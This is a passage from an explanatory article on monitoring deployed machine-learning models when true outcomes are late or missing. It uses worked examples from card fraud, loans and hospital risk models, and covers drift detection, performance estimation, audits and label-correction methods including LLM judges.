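Adding a second model and watching for disagreement doesn't solve this problem, because the second model's answers also follow from the inputs. Explanations of the model's predictions have the same limitation. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares how much each feature contributes to predictions on old and new data. This can be a more sensitive sign of changed model behaviour than the raw inputs. But if neither the inputs nor the model have changed, the contributions haven't either. Customer complaints and analysts' overrides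 are more promising because they add information from outside the inputs, and so serve as early, incomplete labels.

Any estimate of performance made without outcomes depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same. The usual assumption is that the change is purely covariate shift or purely label shift.

Chen and colleagues propose a looser assumption, sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features may change together. In their example, more customers cancel in some states and fewer in others, but customers who cancel in a given state otherwise look the same as before. A monitoring team can then determine the new cancellation rates from unlabelled data, provided the remaining features differ enough between customers who stay and those who cancel. On real datasets with natural shifts, their method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard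 approaches. The method can't work if more than half the features may shift, and a team can't confirm from unlabelled data that only a few have.

### An experiment with 590,000 card transactions

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on 590,540 real e-commerce transactions from a public dataset, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored it over the next five 30-day periods. His monitor tracked the distributions of the model's scores and of 52 features, along with the model's uncertainty. It combined these with the age and completeness of the available labels into one score, where a lower value is a warning.

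He then altered the data in three ways. For covariate drift, he added increasing amounts of random noise to three features. For concept drift, he relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate and left the features unchanged. For the mixed case, he combined noise with changed labels.

These are the results for the last period. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, using their harmonic mean:

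| Change | Model's F1 | Monitor's score | Periods in which the monitor detected the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.294 | – |
| Covariate drift | 0.123 | 0.105 | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed drift | 0.041 | 0.159 | 5 of 5 |
| Concept drift, same inputs | 0.008 | 0.294 | 0 of 5 |

The monitor gave its strongest warning about the change that did the least damage. In the first period, F1 was almost the same with the noise (0.179) as without it (0.178), but this still counted as a detection. When F1 fell almost to zero, the monitor's score was the same as with no change.

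The "5 of 5" results don't show how often a working monitor would detect such drift or raise false alarms. A change counted as detected if the score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the same period without the change, and a bank has no unchanged version of the period to compare against. The "0 of 5" was certain in advance because the monitor received identical inputs. The relabelling also made fraud much rarer, which by itself lowers precision and therefore F1. The experiment is best read as demonstrating the impossibility argument on realistic data.

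### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

An earlier hospital study found the opposite case, a real change in the data that barely affected measured performance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at an Ontario hospital group between 2016 and 2020. The researchers measured how well their model detected 14 conditions by averaging its AUROC over them. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it.

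When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the model's average AUROC hardly changed. A drift detector that combined compressed images with the model's outputs did raise an alarm after a delay, and it later detected the end of the first wave. Kore and colleagues concluded that tracking performance cannot replace tracking the data. That is fair if the aim is to notice a new kind of patient, but for a hospital that wants to know whether its model still works, the same result means a drift alarm is weak evidence of harm.

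The stable average is also weak evidence of safety. COVID-19 was not among the 14 conditions, so a failure to recognise it would not have lowered the AUROC. When a related experiment changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, but the F1 scores of individual conditions varied more. The "true" answers came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and that software could make more mistakes when the reports change.

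The detector's sensitivity varied by patient group. It detected extra patients aged 18 to 35 when they made up 5% of a sample, but extra patients over 65 only when they made up 30%. Sample size also mattered a lot. With 4,000 images, the detector caught a 40% addition of male patients, but with 500 it missed every addition the researchers tried. A small clinic could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

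Badea, Rotaru and colleagues followed this up with a controlled experiment in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (October 2026). Their X-ray models condense each image into 1,024 numbers, from which a final layer calculates 18 outputs. The researchers changed the numbers only in ways that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same to at least 12 decimal places. A monitor of the condensed images raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

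The difference also appeared with 30 ordinary image changes, such as blur, noise and rotation. The monitor of the condensed images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and the output monitor did so in 52%. Typically, about 87% of the change in the condensed images had no effect on the five diagnoses the researchers studied.

Output monitoring was the better guide to only some kinds of harm. The shift in average predicted probabilities best estimated changes in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, but a measure based on the condensed images did best for losses in AUROC and F1. A hospital would therefore have to decide which kind of deterioration it cares about before choosing what to monitor.

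Both main models scored below the study's own quality standard, an average AUROC of 0.75, but the researchers kept them. The ranking of the signals is therefore less reliable. The result of the experiment with unchanged outputs is more reliable, because it follows from the mathematics of the final layer and also held on two other models that met the standard.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

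Some methods try to estimate performance directly instead of waiting for outcomes. The simplest uses the model's own probabilities.

Take four cases with predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and a cut-off of 0.5. The model predicts "yes" for the first two and "no" for the others. If the probabilities are right, the four predictions have a 90%, 80%, 70% and 90% chance of being correct. The expected accuracy is

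(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4 = 82.5%

The same numbers give rough estimates of precision and recall. The two "yes" predictions should contain 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 true positives, so precision is 1.7 / 2 = 85%. All four cases together should contain 2.1 positives, so recall is 1.7 / 2.1 = 81%. The open-source library NannyML offers this method, called confidence-based performance estimation, for whole batches of predictions.

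The calculation works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 turn out to be positive. Many models are not calibrated after training. For example, if fraud is more common in the training data than in live payments, the model's scores will be too high for live payments. An analyst can correct this with labelled data from normal operation.

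Concept drift breaks the calibration again. In this example, cases with low probabilities have become much more likely to be positive, perhaps because thieves have learned what the model considers harmless:

| Model's probability | Prediction | Assumed chance of being right | Actual chance after drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 90% | 90% |
| 0.8 | yes | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | no | 70% | 40% |
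| 0.1 | no | 90% | 50% |
| Average | | 82.5% | 65% |

The estimate remains 82.5% because the model's probabilities haven't changed. Solozobov notes that confidence-based estimates typically overstate performance under concept drift, which is when the bank most needs them to be reliable. The analyst could recalibrate the model, but that requires recent outcomes.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates a model's accuracy without needing calibrated probabilities. If the model is 90% accurate on labelled data, the analyst finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below. Suppose this threshold is 0.62. If 15% of this month's unlabelled cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The method assumes that the share of cases below the threshold keeps matching the error rate. Under concept drift with unchanged inputs, that share stays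 at 10% even if the error rate changes.

It also estimates only overall accuracy, which is of limited use for events as rare as fraud.

### Reusing old outcomes

Importance weighting takes the outcomes the bank already has and reweights them to match the current mix of payments. In the student-card example, payments under $20 rose from 50% to 80% of all payments, so each old small payment gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each larger one gets 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The weighted error rate of the old payments is 0.98%, the figure in the table above. With many features, a classifier can estimate the weights, as in WATCH.

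This assumes covariate shift, meaning that a small payment with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as it was before. The old data must also contain enough payments like the new ones. If a type of payment grows from 0.1% of the total to 20%, each old example of that type counts 200 times. With 10,000 old payments, a fifth of the estimate then depends on ten records.

For label shift, the bank can work backwards from the number of flags. If r is the share of payments that are fraudulent, then

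flagged share = r × recall + (1 − r) × false-positive rate

The false-positive rate is the share of genuine payments that the model flags, normally 80 / 9,850 = 0.81%. If the bank sees 319 flags among 10,000 payments and assumes that recall is still 80%, the estimated fraud rate r is 3.0%, twice the normal rate. The bank can then correct the scores, so that a payment with a calibrated score of 0.30, for example, now has a 47% probability of being fraudulent.

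On the day with 140 flags, the same formula gives a fraud rate of 0.74%, or 74 frauds. That is almost exactly right if half the thieves have given up. If they have only changed their methods, the true number is about twice that, and the bank would wrongly believe that fraud had fallen while its recall was 40%.

### Predicting which decisions are wrong

A second model can also learn where the first one tends to fail, which may be easier than the original task. For instance, a fraud model might do badly on payments to foreign online shops. The second model only has to recognise such payments and doesn't have to detect which are fraudulent.

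Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, built this idea into a monitor at J.P. Morgan. It extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's error tracking, which needs true outcomes, to data that don't have them yet:

1. Train the second model on labelled cases to predict the size of the first model's error.
2. On other labelled cases, choose one cut-off for a "high" true error and another for a high predicted error. The second cut-off selects the suspicious cases. At most 20% of these may be mistakes, and within that limit the selection should catch as many high-error cases as possible.
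3. Track the share of new cases above the second cut-off, and subtract the share of all labelled cases that step 2 selected by mistake.
4. Raise an alarm when a lower bound on the result exceeds an upper bound on the normal share of correctly selected high-error cases, plus a tolerance. The lower bound is a confidence sequence, so people can check it as often as they like.

For example, the monitor might normally select 10% of all cases, with 8% having high errors and 2% selected by mistake. If it later selects 15%, and mistaken selections still make up no more than 2% of all cases, then at least 13% should have high errors, up from 8%. With enough data, this increase triggers the alarm.

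The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the 2 points do not grow. If customers start making payments that look difficult but the model handles well, the monitor may raise a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their tests. The guarantee does not cover missed changes, which can happen when thieves adapt but the inputs stay the same, because the second model then selects the same share of cases as before.

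The researchers compared their method with a simpler one that tracks the average predicted error. They created more than 7,000 shifts in four datasets by leaving certain groups out of the training data and bringing them back later. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second models explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the size of errors, but they were good enough at separating large errors from small ones.

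The two methods' results aren't fully comparable because each method had its own definition of "harmful", based on what it would have detected with the true errors. Under these definitions, about 3,000 shifts were harmful for the new method and about 1,200 for the simpler one.

In a test on natural shifts in US census data, the researchers trained a model for each state on data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The new method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 records after the shift, and 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. An alarm from the new method is therefore worth taking seriously, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that no harmful shift has occurred. Some of the missed shifts may have been tiny, since any increase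 in error counted as harmful.

The results also depend on a usable second model. When Badea and colleagues adapted the selection step to their X-rays, their error predictors explained only 6% to 8% of the variation, and the method did poorly. They point out that this was not a fair test of the method.

### When customers and data faults change the inputs together

All these estimates can go wrong if the recorded inputs are faulty. For example, if payment amounts are mistakenly recorded in cents, importance weighting relies on the model's past results for payments that really were a hundred times as large. Those results are poor evidence of how the model handles small payments recorded as large ones.

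*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening may fall because users are listening less, and then more of them will cancel. It may also fall because the software failed to match users with their listening records and filled in zeros, which makes users no more likely to cancel. The recorded activity may look the same in both cases.

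The researchers simulated both causes and compared three ways of estimating the model's F1. Optimal transport pairs new records with similar old ones and carries over the old outcomes, so it assumes that only the recorded values have changed. These are the average errors in the estimates:

| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
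| Matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption about the cause holds. When the cause is different, or both causes are present, the method does worse than assuming that F1 hasn't changed.

They solve this by recreating both changes in old data with known outcomes. If age is now missing from 60% of logged records, they delete it from 60% of the old records and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then weight the old records to match the current population, using only features that the fault hasn't affected. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

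They tested this on real datasets with simulated faults. For faults that cause missing data, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Data | Assume accuracy is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Recreate both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 3.38 | 2.55 | 5.79 | 1.70 |
| Music subscriptions | 13.45 | 4.87 | 6.27 | 2.95 |
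| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.46 |

Recreating both changes was usually best for other faults and measures too, but assuming no change gave the smallest error for the loan model's F1 score with missing data.

The method can also estimate the effect of a repair by rerunning the test with one fault removed. Without this estimate, a team could easily waste time by repairing the most conspicuous fault first. In a twelve-week example with five simulated faults, a failed match with user profiles affected many records in week 6, but fixing it would hardly have improved the model. In week 9, correcting the units of money amounts was by far the most valuable repair. In week 12, updating old listening data would have lowered F1.

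Most of these tests assume that the team knows which faults have occurred and has logged enough to recreate them. Leest and colleagues found that the estimates became less accurate when some faults went unidentified but remained useful. They haven't yet tried the method on real incidents, where faults may spread through many connected systems.

Even with good logs, an estimate of performance made before the true outcomes arrive can still miss a sharp drop. This happened in week 8 of the example, when the model's performance fell as the share of users cancelling nearly doubled from the week before. The simulated faults did not cause the drop, and the researchers couldn't establish what did. The true outcomes in that example take 37 days to arrive.

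## How are decisions checked when the truth is late or incomplete?

The bank still needs true outcomes to check the estimates it made without them, but it rarely gets a complete and correct list. Some outcomes arrive late, and some are never known because the decision itself prevented anyone from finding out. A decision can also change the outcome that was predicted, and people sometimes disagree about what the right answer was.

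### Late outcomes

The bank scores 600,000 payments before the first day's outcomes are complete. Solozobov reports that payment companies commonly wait even longer, observing payments for 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model. Regulated firms also need time to check and approve software changes. With both delays, he writes, six months or more can pass between noticing a possible problem and confirming it.

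If the bank uses only the outcomes that arrive early, it will overestimate the model's recall. Suppose analysts confirm the 120 frauds that the model caught within a day, but after a week customers have reported only 10 of the 30 it missed. Recall then appears to be 120 / 130 = 92%, although it is really 120 / 150 = 80%. This delay tends to make the most recent week look better than earlier ones, because customers have had less time to report the frauds that the model missed.

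When fraud reports arrive late, the bank can compare groups of payments at the same age. If a normal day's payments lead to about 10 reports of missed fraud within a week, chance typically moves that count by only about 3. If last Monday's payments led to 20, the bank has a strong warning after seven days instead of 60. This comparison assumes that customers report fraud as quickly as before. If the bank adds a "report fraud" button to its app, early reports will rise even though the model is no worse.

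A hospital can also check predictions against an outcome that arrives sooner. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days. The hospital can track how well the same scores predict five-day survival and treat a decline in performance as an early warning. This check would miss a problem that affects only patients who die in the third week.

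### A simulated decline with late labels

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) measures how label delay affects an alarm. The researchers trained a model on a survey about mental health at technology companies to predict whether a respondent had sought treatment. They also used the survey to estimate cause-and-effect relations between the answers, and built a simulator that generates new respondents from these relations. Then they weakened one of the relations in 20 steps until it was half as strong. This made simulated respondents whose mental health interfered with their work less likely to seek treatment, but did not change the distribution of the model's inputs.

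The model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but monitors of its inputs gave no reliable signal. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the three most important inputs and a monitor of compressed records found nothing. A Jensen-Shannon monitor of all 22 inputs raised alerts at 14 of the 21 points measured, but these alerts came from sampling noise and began before precision had fallen.

Lafrance and colleagues also tested an alarm that used true outcomes and went off when precision was more than five points below its starting value. They assumed 300 cases a day, so the whole test covered about 35 days:

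| Label delay | First alarm | Continuous alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | about day 10 | from about day 17 |
| One week | about day 17 | from about day 23 |
| One month | never | never |
| One year | never | never |

With a one-month delay, the monitor raised no alarm because by day 35 it had outcomes only for the first few days, when precision was still normal. It would almost certainly have raised one if the test had continued for another month.

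The researchers mainly recommend using the simulator to find weaknesses before release. Precision fell below 0.70 when the relation was weakened by about a third, though repeated runs put that figure anywhere between 21% and 44%. They also weakened the relations for four other influential inputs by up to half, and none of these changes kept precision below the limit for long. A team could therefore concentrate its early checks on the one fragile relation. However, the simulator can only test scenarios that someone has thought of, and it assumes that the survey includes every important common cause.

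### Refused loans and other missing outcomes

A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 700, and 35 of them default. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 people it refused might have defaulted if approved, so the default rate for all applicants could be anything from 3.5% to 33.5%. If the lender's model starts refusing reliable applicants, the figures for approved loans may not get worse.

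Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) relates to its work on monitoring. Suppose a test is positive for 100 patients, and biopsies show that 60 of them have the disease. Doctors also take biopsies from 90 of the 900 patients with negative results and find nine more cases. Among patients with a biopsy, the test appears to have caught 60 of 69 cases, or 87%. But if doctors chose those 90 patients at random, each represents ten, so the test missed about 90 cases and caught about 60 of 150, or 40%. If doctors chose the patients who looked most ill, the true rate is somewhere between 40% and 87%.

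A lender can get the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it approves 15 of 300 such applicants and three default, the estimated default rate for all 300 is 20%. With so few loans, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%, so the lender would have to continue for months to get a more precise estimate, and it would lose money on some of these loans. It could reduce the losses by lending smaller amounts, but small loans are easier to repay, so they give less accurate information about large ones.

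Blocked card payments are easier to check because the cardholder usually knows whether they tried to make the payment. The bank can text or call them to get the missing label without letting any fraud through.

### When the decision changes the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. The Scottish health service gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. Doctors may act on the score and prevent some admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* warns that the observed risk may then be lower than the predicted risk.

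For an invented example, take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would fall ill without treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 50 who would fall ill. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent four out of five illnesses:

| | No treatment | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who fall ill | 50 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
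| Apparent precision | 50% | 10% |
| Apparent recall | 50% | 17% |

Although the model is as good as before and 40 people have avoided an illness, the hospital's dashboard shows a sharp drop in its performance. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found large errors of this kind in simulations. When the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured recall was off by about 40% of its true value and precision by about 65%. A hospital that trusted such figures might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

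A prediction can also cause the outcome used to check it. If a model predicts that a patient will die soon and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can still rank patients accurately after deployment while the decisions based on it harm them. A drop in measured performance is sometimes a good sign.

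The most reliable remedy is to hide the prediction for a random group of patients and evaluate the model on them. Ansari and colleagues consider this ethically difficult as a permanent arrangement, because once doctors rely on a model, hiding its warnings may put those patients at risk. The overall number of patients who fall ill isn't a good substitute, because it also depends on the season, how well the treatment works and whether doctors trust the model.

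### Monitoring only untreated patients

Feng and colleagues studied a monitor that uses only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment can't have changed. The monitor checks whether the predicted risks are still calibrated for this group. It doesn't use the group's overall error rate, which would be misleading because doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated.

This works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would fall ill without treatment. Doctors may also base this choice on other recorded information, as long as the monitor accounts for it.

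Tracking outcomes among untreated patients can reveal a change in risk even when doctors rely on something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looks, provided that the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose doctors treat the sickest-looking patients, so only 25% of the untreated patients with a 30% risk score fall ill. If that figure later rises to 35%, the five-point bias cancels out in the comparison, and the hospital can conclude that the risk has risen by ten points.

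This monitor is less useful when doctors trust the model too much. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the risk changed mainly for high-risk patients, the monitor took much longer to detect the change because it could observe hardly any of them. In another simulation, doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor just as the model got worse. The changing bias hid part of the decline and reduced the monitor's chance of detecting it by 30%.

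The researchers also replayed 2,434 hospital records through a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They counted patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. The monitor, which they set to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm, raised an alarm in late 2020, and its chart had begun to climb in May. By then the hospital had changed how it gave these drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The alarm alone couldn't show which of these was responsible.

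### Six ways to monitor a model that changes outcomes

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compares several monitors. It simulates a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a doctor can arrange a follow-up appointment or send the patient home without one.

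They tested three criteria for an alarm:

- The model's predictions, positive or negative, are right less often than a set minimum.
- The same happens within a particular group of patients.
- The predicted risks are too extreme in any group, such as 90% for patients whose real risk is 70%.

They applied each criterion to data from ordinary care and to data in which a random draw helped decide who got an appointment. The first two criteria need weights to correct for the doctors' choices. A patient who had a 20% chance of being sent home without an appointment, and was sent home, counts five times, to represent similar patients who did get one. But if doctors almost always follow the model, some of these chances are close to zero and a few patients get very large weights, and if a chance is exactly zero, there are no patients with that decision to weight.

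Monitoring without any correction detected changes fastest when the risk changed for all patients, partly because the appointments had already lowered the model's measured precision. In other cases it was among the slowest methods. Of the methods that corrected for the doctors' choices, the check for overly extreme risks was consistently the best at detecting a change. It needs no weights, and it worked about as well with ordinary data as with randomised data.

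Randomising sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, who were rare in ordinary care, but slowed it down when the change affected patients without appointments. A hospital could therefore reasonably start with the third criterion and data from ordinary care. That choice assumes that doctors have no unrecorded reasons for their decisions. Also, an alarm may only mean that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

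### Adding back the prevented cases

These monitors detect that performance has changed but don't estimate the model's current precision or recall. Ansari and colleagues do this by estimating how many illnesses the model prevented and adding them back:

true precision = observed precision + prevented cases / flagged cases

In the example with 1,000 patients, treatment lowered the risk of flagged patients from 50% to 10%. If the hospital knows that treatment lowers risk by 40 percentage points and that nobody received it before the model was deployed, it can calculate that the model prevented 40 cases among the 100 flagged patients. Precision is then 10% + 40 / 100 = 50%, the correct figure. In simulations, the corrected estimates closely followed the true values.

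Any error in the assumed effect of treatment causes an error in the estimated precision. Suppose the model gets worse, and only 20 of the 100 flagged patients would fall ill without treatment. Treatment still prevents four out of five cases, so four patients fall ill. If the hospital still assumes a reduction of 40 percentage points, it will estimate a precision of 44% when the true figure is 20%. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of treatment may need its own monitoring. Their method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts, and so far the method handles only yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient or hospital stay.

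If a change might be feedback from the model's own predictions, a method called CB-PDD is meant to show whether they caused it or something external did. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such feedback, lists CB-PDD among the available monitoring tools.

### Disputed and noisy labels

Even an outcome that arrives on time may be wrong. A cardholder may forget a purchase and report it as fraud, or may never notice a fraudulent charge of $4. Two radiologists may disagree about the same X-ray.

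Small error rates matter a lot when the event is rare. Suppose customers wrongly dispute 0.2% of the 9,770 genuine payments that the model didn't flag. That adds about 20 false reports to the 30 real missed frauds, so recall appears to be 71% instead of 80%.

A simple precaution is to give disputed cases their own status instead of forcing them into "fraud" or "not fraud". If 120 of the 200 flagged payments are fraudulent, 70 are genuine and 10 are in dispute, precision is between 60% and 65%. If the bank only needs to know whether precision is above 50%, it doesn't have to settle the disputes first.

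When people grade the cases, an organisation can measure their mistakes by having a panel of experts re-examine a sample. Suppose reviewers find errors in 12% of a chatbot's answers. The panel concludes that they notice 90% of real errors and wrongly reject 2% of good answers. If r is the true error rate, then

0.12 = 0.90 × r + 0.02 × (1 − r)

which gives r = 11.4%. The correction is small here, but it would be large if only 3% of answers had been marked wrong, because most of those could be reviewers' mistakes.

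The reviewers can also change. If a new team applies stricter rules in June, the error rate will jump even though the chatbot is the same. To detect this, the organisation can mix some old, settled cases into the review queue without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers now reject more of these too, at least part of the jump comes from the grading.

### Random audits and how large they need to be

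In a random audit, an organisation picks cases at random and has people find the right answers. A bank that screens payments can get some answers this way within days, including answers for unflagged payments that nobody would otherwise examine until a customer complained.

The trouble is that missed frauds are rare. The bank has 30 among 9,800 unflagged payments a day, so auditing 300 of them finds

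300 × 30 / 9,800 ≈ 0.9

or about one. If each audit takes ten minutes, that is 50 hours of work a day. On four days out of ten, the auditors will find nothing, and this is hardly reassuring. After 300 audits without a single fraud, the bank can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of unflagged payments are fraudulent. That would still allow up to 98 missed frauds a day, more than three times the normal number.

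The audit results become useful when the bank adds them up over many days. In 30 days it audits 9,000 payments and finds about 28 frauds. From these it estimates that it misses between about 19 and 41 frauds a day and that recall is between about 74% and 86%. If recall fell to 60%, the audits would find about 18 frauds in ten days instead of the usual nine, a clear warning seven weeks before the outcomes are complete. But if recall fell only from 80% to 75%, the bank would need about five months of audits to have an 80% chance of noticing, so it would do better to wait for the outcomes.

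The number of audits needed for a 95% confidence interval is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected rate and e is the acceptable margin of error:

| What the audit measures | Expected rate | Margin | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments among those flagged | 40% | ±5 points | 369 |
| Wrong answers from a chatbot | 10% | ±3 points | 385 |
| Frauds among unflagged payments | 0.31% | ±0.1 points | about 11,700 |

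The total number of decisions has little effect on the precision of an audit once that total is much larger than the sample. An audit of 385 answers is about as informative for a chatbot that gives ten million answers as for one that gives ten thousand.

The bank can find more frauds by auditing more of the suspicious payments. Suppose 800 unflagged payments have scores just below the threshold and include 20 of the 30 missed frauds. If half of the 300 audits go to this group, the bank finds about four frauds a day instead of one. But the estimate of total missed frauds becomes only about 15% more precise, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the other 9,000 payments. These need regular audits too, since thieves who have learned to avoid detection will get low scores.

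*Not Your Grandfather's Test Set* (Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to reduce labelling by choosing which cases to label. The method groups labelled cases by the model's confidence, measures accuracy in each group, and selects new cases for people to label from the groups where results vary most. It also reweights old cases to match current traffic. It needed 80% to 100% fewer new labels than ordinary testing to estimate accuracy with the same precision. However, the tests created shifts by changing the mix of cases, which reweighting can correct. A bank should keep at least part of its audit random in case the relation between payments and fraud has changed.

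Auditors' mistakes also limit how much the bank can learn. If auditors wrongly label 0.3% of genuine payments as fraud, half of the "missed frauds" they find will be genuine payments.

### Risk monitoring with labels

A bank that adds up audit results every day needs a rule for when they justify an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas provided one in their work on tracking a model's risk, which here means its average error or loss. Their rule compares cautious estimates of the risk before and after release:

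alarm if L(now) > U(before) + tolerance

U is an upper bound on the risk before release, calculated once from labelled test cases. L is a lower bound on the risk since release, taken from a confidence sequence. Suppose a chatbot made errors in 8% of test answers, U is 9%, and the chatbot's owner accepts an increase of two percentage points. The alarm goes off when L for live answers passes 11%.

If the owner allows a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, each of the two bounds typically gets 2.5%. The rule requires no assumption about the kind of drift, and the live data may keep changing. The rule can also use a relative tolerance, such as a 20% increase in risk, or a fixed maximum.

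Labels can arrive one at a time or in delayed batches, and not every decision needs one. But the labeled decisions must be representative of all the decisions the monitor is supposed to cover. A random audit provides such a sample. Using the first week's fraud reports instead could cause a false alarm or hide a real problem, because they aren't representative.

The monitor for changing data can also be slow to detect a rise in risk because it tracks the average since it started. If a chatbot has an 8% error rate for 100 days and then 16%, the average takes another 60 days to reach 11%, and the lower bound takes even longer. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting new tests regularly, which shortens the delay but weakens the false-alarm guarantee.

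### Prediction-powered monitoring

Human labels are expensive. A language model can grade another system's outputs cheaply and by the thousands, but this "model judge" may be biased. Prediction-powered inference measures that bias using a small set of answers that humans also grade, then corrects for it.

Suppose the judge finds errors in 8% of a chatbot's answers overall. On a random audited sample, the judge finds 9% and people find 12%. The judge's figure is three points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate is

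8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%

The judge's figures, 9% for the sample compared with the usual 8%, suggest that the sample happened to contain slightly more bad answers than usual. The correction adjusts for this, which the owner would not do by using the 12% that people found.

The judge helps more when it agrees more often with people about individual answers. If people and the judge both grade an audit sample of 500 answers, the judge alone grades another 10,000, and they disagree on 5% of the audit sample, the margin of error is about ±2.0 points, compared with ±2.8 for the human labels alone. The owner would need about twice as many human labels to get the same precision without the judge. If they disagree on 15%, the margin grows to about ±3.4 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone.

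A weight η (eta) can prevent this:

estimate = η × judge overall + (people on sample − η × judge on sample)

Setting η = 1 gives the calculation above, while η = 0 leaves the judge out. With η = 0.5, the result is 4% + (12% − 4.5%) = 11.5%. The best weight would be about 0.9 in the case with 5% disagreement and about 0.25 in the case with 15%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this estimate with Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. The method calculates the weight from earlier data only, so the weight can't bias the current estimate. The false-alarm guarantee then holds no matter how poor the judge is, though a poor judge may delay the alarm.

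They tested the method with one human-labelled case and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In one experiment, they added more and more noise to photographs while a larger image model supplied the missing labels. In another, a small language model answered test questions that became harder from step 200, and other language models acted as judges. These are the approximate steps at which the alarms went off:

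| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with labels and predictions | Alarm with labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Language model | 280 | 500 | 530 |

The method shortened the delay modestly, by 20% for photographs and 12% for the language model, measured from when the risk passed the limit. By step 500, the method had used 7,500 unlabelled answers to save 30 human labels. That may still be worthwhile if a doctor has to provide each label, but someone has to pay for the judge and maintain it.

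Better judges shortened the delay more. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and an adjustable weight, the alarm came at about step 450, a delay roughly a third shorter than with labels alone. With the weakest judge, it came at step 509 with an adjustable weight and at step 528 with the weight fixed at 1. In the photograph task, a fixed weight combined with an inaccurate model could be slower than labels alone, while an adjustable weight was about as fast as labels alone.

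The gain is small partly because the corrected estimate for a single step can fall below 0 or rise above 1, even though an error rate cannot. The confidence sequence has to allow for this wider range, which offsets some of the benefit of the extra data. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a working monitor. A stricter limit would delay all of these alarms.

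The correction needs current human labels. Labels that are 60 days old show how biased the judge was then, but the judge may make different mistakes on today's cases. People can usually grade a fresh sample of chatbot responses the same day, but no auditor can know today whether a borrower will repay a loan.

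## When should a deviation go to a person, and what should follow?

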